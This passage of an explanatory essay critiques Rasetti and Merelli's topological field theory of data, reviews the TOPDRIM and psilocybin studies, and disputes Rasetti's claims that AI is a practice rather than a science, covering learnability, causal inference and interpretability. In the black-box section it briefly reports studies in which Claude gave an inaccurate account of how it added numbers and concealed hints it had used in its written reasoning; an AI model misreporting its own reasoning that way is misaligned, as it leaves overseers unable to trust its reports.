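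The circle is again a simple example, because its alphabet needs only one letter, f, for a flip. Two flips cancel out, so any string with an even number of f's leaves the circle as it was. An automaton with two states can recognise these strings by switching state at every letter. For real data, such a machine would detect when two different sequences of changes have the same effect. Rasetti hopes that people could then use the language to search for patterns without saying in advance what the data are about.

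Rasetti and Merelli acknowledge that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. They also warn that sorting the shapes may become unmanageably complex or even undecidable. They do not construct an automaton for any actual data set.

### What the researchers have built

The abstract of the 2015 paper describes it as a programme set out "almost verbatim, with no formulas". The Cambridge chapter adds formulas, but most are standard definitions from topology and algebra. In both texts Rasetti and Merelli say that they have worked out the grand design but that several details remain.

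The European Union funded the work through TOPDRIM, a project that Merelli coordinated. According to the University of Camerino's *Topology Driven Methods for Complex Systems*, the project aimed to use the topology of data to describe how complex systems change. Its members applied persistent homology to a wide range of problems, which Rucco, Mamuye and colleagues review in *Survey of TOPDRIM applications of Topological Data Analysis*.

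In one of these applications, the researchers tested 76 small electric motors. They plotted each motor's vibrations in three dimensions, using readings from different moments as coordinates, and looked for holes in the cloud of points. They compared the results with an expert's verdicts and concluded that the good motors produced a cloud with one loop, while the faulty ones produced no loop. Their explanation is puzzling, because they associate regular vibration with the faulty motors, and a regular signal normally traces a loop in such a plot. The method may well work, but the researchers evidently could not tell why from the shape alone.

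Another team looked for epileptic seizures in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It divided each recording into two-minute windows and summarised the lifetimes of the holes in each window as a single number, called persistent entropy. This number changed sharply in the three windows around the start of a seizure, but not in a healthy person's recording. The survey describes only these two recordings, so it is hard to know how often the method would raise false alarms.

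The project also began work on formal languages, including one for the simpler ways an RNA molecule can fold. But none of the applications in the survey uses the field theory. Rucco and colleagues list the connection between topological data analysis and "a topological field theory of data" as future work.

### The psilocybin study

Rasetti and Merelli cite two applications as early confirmation of their programme: a model of the immune system and a study of psilocybin, the main psychoactive substance in magic mushrooms. The psilocybin study came partly from the ISI Foundation. In *Homological scaffolds of brain functional networks*, Petri, Expert and colleagues (2014) analysed scans of 15 healthy volunteers. Each had two 12-minute scans, 14 days apart. Halfway through each scan, a doctor injected either 2 milligrams of psilocybin or a salt-water placebo.

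The researchers divided the brain into 169 regions and measured how closely the activity of each pair was correlated, after allowing for all the other regions. They then linked the most strongly correlated pairs first and added weaker links one by one, using strength of correlation in place of distance. They compare choosing such a sequence to choosing "the type of goggles one wears to analyse the data."

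The two conditions produced similar numbers of loops. On psilocybin, most loops were shorter-lived than on placebo, but a few lasted longer. To see which connections mattered, the researchers gave each link a weight equal to the total lifetime of the loops it belonged to. Among the heaviest links, 374 appeared on psilocybin and 165 on placebo, with only 29 in common. Many of the heavy links on psilocybin joined regions from communities that were separate on placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug leads to a different and more widespread pattern of communication, rather than simply making the brain random.

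This finding fits badly with the rule that short-lived holes are noise, since an abundance of short-lived loops was one of the main signs of the drug. The distribution of thousands of short-lived loops carries information even though any single one may mean nothing.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Petri and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for the difference in the loops' lifetimes, but they pooled the loops from all the volunteers, and loops from the same brain are not independent. A more cautious test would swap the drug and placebo labels within each person and count how often the difference came out at least as large. With 15 people there are only 2¹⁵, or 32,768, ways to assign the labels, so the p-value could not fall below about 0.00003.

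The blogger who heard Rasetti speak in 2014 reported in *The topological structure of big data* that the method could tell whether a patient had taken the drug. The published study shows a difference between groups of scans, but does not test whether the method could classify a new one. Topology also isn't necessary to detect the drug's effect. *Psilocybin desynchronizes brain networks* treated each brain's table of connections as a vector, measured ordinary straight-line distances, and found a much larger change on psilocybin than on the stimulant methylphenidate. This simpler method doesn't reveal loops, but it detects the effect in the kind of vector space that Rasetti and Merelli reject.

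Computing time limits the approach too. According to the blogger, Rasetti favoured Betti numbers because the time needed to calculate them grows only as a power of the size of the problem. But that size is the number of pieces in the simplicial complex, which can double with every extra point. If all 169 brain regions were linked, the full complex would have about 7 × 10⁵⁰ pieces. Petri and colleagues could do the calculation because finding loops requires nothing larger than triangles, of which there are at most 790,244.

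The study used only persistent homology and weighted networks derived from it, with no action, gauge group or automaton. It is therefore some evidence that topology can reveal interesting patterns in brain data, but no evidence for the field theory.

### A method or a theory?

Rodin, who does not discuss Rasetti and Merelli, argues that topological data analysis is a method and not a theory of whatever it studies. Doctors use X-rays to examine a broken bone, and nobody concludes that X-rays play a part in how the skeleton works. Similarly, finding a hole in medical data does not show that holes explain the disease.

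Rodin calls some uses of the method shallow and others deep. Rodin counts its use to identify a new type of breast cancer as shallow, because another method could in principle have found the same type and topology does not help to explain it. The deepest case on Rodin's list is a study of how contagion spreads through a network. The connections are part of the explanation there, so researchers can use the shape of the data to test and adjust a model of the spread. The brain study falls in between, because brain regions do form a network, but Petri and colleagues say they still need to find out what the unusually persistent links do.

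This distinction is awkward for Rasetti. Persistent homology does rely on theory, as Rodin stresses, but the theory is purely mathematical. It applies to tumours, motors and purchases alike because it assumes nothing about any of them. For the same reason, the shape of the data does not establish the cause, as with the barometer and the storms.

Rodin quotes Anderson's advice to "view data mathematically first and establish a context for it later." Rasetti and Merelli even use nearly the same words to introduce their own approach, but they expect the mathematics itself to help establish the context.

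In practice, topology is now used together with machine learning, although Rasetti and Merelli had presented their field theory as a possible alternative to it. *Position Paper* (2024), an overview of topological deep learning, credits persistent homology with victories in the D3R Grand Challenges, an annual competition in computer-aided drug design. It also describes neural networks that learn directly on simplicial complexes, which lets them use relations among three or more things at once.

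By 2025, researchers were also trying to overcome the limits of persistent homology, which ignores any change that leaves the holes as they are. A loop of four points and a loop of five have the same Betti numbers, but their Laplacians differ because heat spreads around them at different rates. Newer methods track these rates as the threshold rises, and so record changes of shape that Betti numbers miss. They use the Laplacian that Rasetti and Merelli chose for their field theory, but they don't need the theory's gauge group or formal language.

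## Why does he call artificial intelligence a practice and not a science?

Rasetti calls artificial intelligence a practice because its builders can make it work without a theory of what intelligence is. The idea goes back to 2019, when he described three views on how people might build machines that really think. Some expected to succeed once computers were large and fast enough, and others once they had better learning algorithms and far more data. Rasetti thought people would first have to understand how evolution built the brain and find the principles that let the brain make sense of the world from limited data. He compared finding these principles to Newton's discovery of common laws behind motions that had seemed unrelated.

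So far, the other two groups have been closer to the truth, because today's language models owe far more to computing power, data and better algorithms than to neuroscience. But Rasetti had a point about limited data. Children usually hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, over 100,000 times as many. Researchers have no generally accepted explanation for the difference.

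By 2025 Rasetti was giving the missing principles as his reason for denying that AI is a science. He told Start Magazine that AI is "a very refined practice", and that saying so has often offended his colleagues. In the 2026 brief, he says a science must have rigorous definitions, "no-go" theorems about what is impossible, criteria for choosing the best training data, and an absolute method for telling whether a correlation is causal. He also complains that nobody can see how a deep neural network reaches its results.

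Yet he calls AI the only tool for extracting something useful from today's data, and the only way to control a world in which the slightest disturbance can lead to disaster. This is awkward because he also thinks programmers have no idea how to repair their networks when they fail. But the two views fit his reply to Wired, since a practice can be indispensable without providing understanding.

### Defining intelligence

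Other sciences began without definitions of their basic concepts. People had thermometers in the 17th century, but William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did not define temperature independently of any particular material until 1848. Engineers had run steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 what limits their efficiency. Biologists still disagree about what life is. The lack of a definition therefore can't be enough to disqualify AI as a science, although the steam engine is a good example of a practice that came before its science.

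Rigorous definitions of intelligence do exist. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, and the simple ones count most. But no algorithm can calculate K in every case, so nobody can calculate the exact score.

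François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence is closer to Rasetti's interests. It measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and built-in knowledge, so a model that needs trillions of words scores lower than a child. But researchers have several definitions and don't agree on one.

Rasetti has tried to devise a measure of intelligence himself. He told Start Magazine that he had to invent unusual algebras for it, apparently ones without transitivity. Transitivity means that if A exceeds B and B exceeds C, then A exceeds C. If intelligence lacks this property, people and machines may beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and no single number can rank them. He would then be faulting AI for lacking a measure that can't exist, at least in its usual form.

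### What machines provably cannot learn

Machine learning already has no-go theorems. Suppose a program must learn which points on a line are "yes" points, given only that they fill a single interval. For any two points, there are intervals that contain both, only the first, only the second, or neither. For three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. The largest number of points that the possible rules can split in every way is called the VC dimension, which is two here. A program can learn the rule approximately from enough random examples, whatever their distribution, if the VC dimension is finite. No program can guarantee this if it is infinite.

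Other parts of AI fit Rasetti's description better. One is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who teaches a university course on alignment, says in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) that the field still has no standard textbook or accepted body of mathematical theory. He runs his course like a humanities seminar.

Rasetti also claims that a wrong choice of training data can lead to undecidable situations, and credits this to the computer scientist Shai Ben-David. But the theorem that Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues proved in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017; journal version 2019) is about a different problem. A learner sees random points from an unknown source on the line from 0 to 1, and must then name a finite set of points that captures nearly as much of the probability as any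 finite set could.

They showed that the answer depends on a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends some of them to Bob, who must name a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. A learner exists only if Alice can keep to a fixed limit on how many points she sends, however large her set is.

With whole numbers, Alice can always send just her largest number. If she holds 3, 8 and 20, she sends 20, and Bob names every number from 0 to 20. This fails on the line, because infinitely many points lie below any point except 0. Another strategy works if there are finitely many sizes of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the line, but not otherwise. Mathematicians cannot prove or disprove that condition from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics.

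The examples in this problem arrive at random, so nobody chooses a training set. Nobody has "observed" such cases either, to use Rasetti's word. A computer that stores each point in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴ points, so Bob could name them all. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their case may not arise in practice.

Ben-David has since found the same difficulty in a more familiar kind of problem. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) consider a learner that sees only positive examples, such as patients with a confirmed disease, and must pick its answer from a fixed collection of rules. For one such collection, ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that a learner can succeed without making random choices, though a learner that makes them can succeed. For countable sets of possible examples, the paper also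 gives a combinatorial test for which collections can be learned without random choices.

They also stress that a statement the axioms can neither prove nor disprove is very different from a question that no algorithm can answer. In *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, Taylor (2019) avoids confusion by using "undecidable" only for the question and calling the statement "independent".

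Rasetti could find better support in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022), which establishes both kinds of limit for learners that a computer can run. For example, a collection of rules might have a VC dimension that grows with every step a certain program runs. The collection is then learnable only if the program eventually stops, and no algorithm can determine whether every program stops. If the program searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops only when it finds one, ZFC cannot prove whether the collection is learnable, provided its axioms are sound.

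Even here, the difficulty comes from the rules, not the choice of data. A badly chosen training set can make a program fail, as with the missing cyclones, but that failure has nothing to do with undecidability.

Statisticians do have criteria for choosing good data. The best way to estimate the slope of a straight line from four measurements between −1 and 1 is to take two at each end. The variance of the estimate is then 25% of the variance of a single measurement, compared with 45% if the four are evenly spaced. But if the true relationship is a curve, measurements taken only at the two ends can't reveal it. The best data depend on what the scientist already assumes, which is a better argument for theory than the one Rasetti takes from Ben-David.

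### Correlation and cause

Rasetti told Start Magazine, without giving a source, that 80% of human knowledge is causal. He counts AI's inability to recognise causes among its great weaknesses, though in the brief he makes an exception for training examples that state the causes explicitly. The exception is larger than he seems to realise, because the text that language models learn from is full of causal statements.

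His demand for an absolute method is too strong. Suppose that A affects B and B affects C. Then A and C are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. The same is true if C affects B and B affects A, or if B affects both A and C. Without further assumptions, no one can tell these three arrangements apart, however much data they have. In 1990, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl worked out which causal diagrams produce identical patterns of this kind. Their result is a no-go theorem for causal inference that rules out the absolute method.

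An experimenter can learn more by changing B and seeing whether A or C changes. Physicists and doctors rely on experiments for the same reason, and people still consider physics a science.

Tests of language models give mixed results. Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 correctly identified the cause in 97% of pairs such as altitude and temperature. But it worked from the names of the quantities, without measurements, and had memorised part of the test. Jin and colleagues removed this help by using abstract variables and asking which causal claims followed from a list of correlations. The 17 models they tested did little better than chance. In 2025, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar found that models trained to reason step by step did much better on the same test, and that dividing the task into stages improved results further. The weakness Rasetti describes was real, but it has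 shrunk quickly.

Models can also choose their own experiments. In a 2025 study, GX-Chen and colleagues adapted a test from child psychology in which a machine switches on when certain objects are placed on it. The models decided which objects to try. They usually found the answer when any one of the right objects was enough, but often failed when the machine needed two together. Adults show the same bias. The models improved when the researchers had them list possible explanations and eliminate those the results contradicted.

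With laboratory robots, AI systems can run such experiments physically. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein, which an automated laboratory then tested. The best mixture cut the cost by 40%. The system gained practical causal knowledge by changing the ingredients and measuring the effect, without necessarily explaining why the best mixture works. Rasetti's objection applies to a machine that only receives data, as it would to a person who did the same.

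### How language models work

Rasetti told Start Magazine that ChatGPT goes through the whole dictionary and checks how often each word appears next to every other word, or one or two places away, but this describes older programs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words, so most sensible ones never appear in any collection of text, and counting cannot distinguish them from nonsense.

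A transformer repeatedly updates each word's vector with information from earlier words. How much each earlier word contributes depends on how well its vector matches the current word's, and the network learns during training what counts as a match. After "the keys to the cabinet", a model based on counts of neighbouring words would favour "is", because "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are". A transformer can give more weight to "keys" and predict "are".

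In the same interview, Rasetti calls the transformer a kind of interpolator with billions of parameters, which is a more accurate description. He then tries to explain its success with statistical mechanics. He argues that language is not ergodic, but that so many parameters make the system noisy enough that one can use the probability distribution of an ergodic system.

The formula does come from physics. A word with score s gets a probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the "temperature". With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% when T is 1, and about 51%, 31% and 19% when T is 2. But the formula turns any list of scores into probabilities and doesn't require ergodicity. The parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model, so they are not noise either.

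### The black box

Rasetti describes deep learning as machine learning repeated on its own results. He says each round works on a representation of a representation, and after a couple of rounds the process loses contact with reality. In the brief, he compares this to the situation of the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall.

The comparison misdescribes ordinary training, which adjusts all the layers of a network together to reduce the error of its final prediction, so the last layer is also fitted to the data. Rasetti's comparison fits better when one model learns from another's output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on output from the previous one, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. Later work found that keeping the original human text in the training data can prevent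 this collapse in quality.

Rasetti has a stronger case when he complains that programmers don't know what calculations a network has performed, but it is no longer right to say they have "no idea". Anthropic's researchers traced some of these calculations in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal signal for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". Replacing it with the signal for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

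They also found that Claude added two numbers by estimating the total and separately working out the last digit. But when they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers' method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of what the model did.

Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Archive for May, 2026* that readers could follow this text to see how an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem of Paul Erdős's that month. But the working can be incomplete. In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers included hints in questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its working only about a quarter of the time.

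Rasetti finds a further limit in Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He argues that an AI that improves itself likewise cannot justify its own correctness, so any guarantee must come from something outside it, which has limits of its own. This is a fair warning against machines that certify themselves, but it applies equally to mathematicians, who still manage to check proofs. A small separate program can verify a particular result even if nobody can show that the system behind it is always right. Rasetti is wrong to conclude from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a property has no formal proof, there must be a way to break it. The theorem guarantees only that there is some mathematical structure in which the axioms hold and the property fails, and this need not be the real machine.

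### Creativity and the improbable

In 2019 Rasetti expected it to be a very long time before people asked machines to be creative. In 2026 he still held that language models tend to produce what is probable, whereas human creativity "promotes the improbable" and breaks paradigms.

However, probability is a poor guide to creativity. If a model writes 1,000 words, each with a 90% chance of coming next, the chance of that exact text is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Random letters are even less probable. A creative result has to be both new and good. Mathematics is a useful place to look for one because a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

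On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture is about equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 1, in arithmetic where numbers wrap around as on a clock. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because you can guess x₁ and work out the others. Khot conjectured that when only 99% can hold, finding values that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard, provided the clock has enough numbers. For many NP-hard problems, nobody knows a fast method. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, at first thought a message about it was a joke.

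The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), reports her first reaction in his post *The Mathocalypse*, which was that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test." A code here is a redundant way of writing a solution that lets someone test it by reading only a few symbols. After studying the proof for weeks with Khot and others, Moshkovitz still regarded the new code as its main innovation, and she suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

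Other results contradicted what most experts believed. The time needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, where ω is 3 for the method taught in schools. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many computer scientists were extremely confident that the best possible value was 2. A system that merely repeated the most probable opinion would have given that answer, but OpenAI's models found a method with ω = 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can do better.

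Machines have also begun to produce no-go theorems of the kind Rasetti expects from a science, though not yet a general theory of AI. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a result Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. It implies that any procedure that computes the permanent using only addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

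Rasetti can still reply that people posed these problems and that solving a problem is not the same as breaking a paradigm. He could add that the machines' explanations are poor. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and at first almost nobody understood any of the new proofs. Aaronson wants to keep human understanding central partly because mathematicians who grasp the new ideas could use them elsewhere. But a general claim that language models cannot promote the improbable can no longer be defended.

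None of this supports Anderson's argument, and neither does Hassabis's relativity test. The models learned from enormous amounts of data, but they produced definitions, constructions and proofs. Although a proof is not a theory of a phenomenon, it is not a correlation either.

The Riemann hypothesis illustrates the difference. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line, and much of what mathematicians know about prime numbers depends on it. By 2004 a computer had checked the first ten trillion of these zeros and found no exception. Mathematicians still wanted a proof, because similar evidence had been misleading before. A standard formula for the number of primes up to a given limit has given too high a figure in every exact comparison anyone has made, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must give too low a figure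 at some larger limit.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a general form of the Riemann hypothesis. One version of the proof has 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, refers ironically to a 2021 term for language models as programs that string together likely words. Mathematicians still needed a proof after checking ten trillion zeros, because correlation was not enough.
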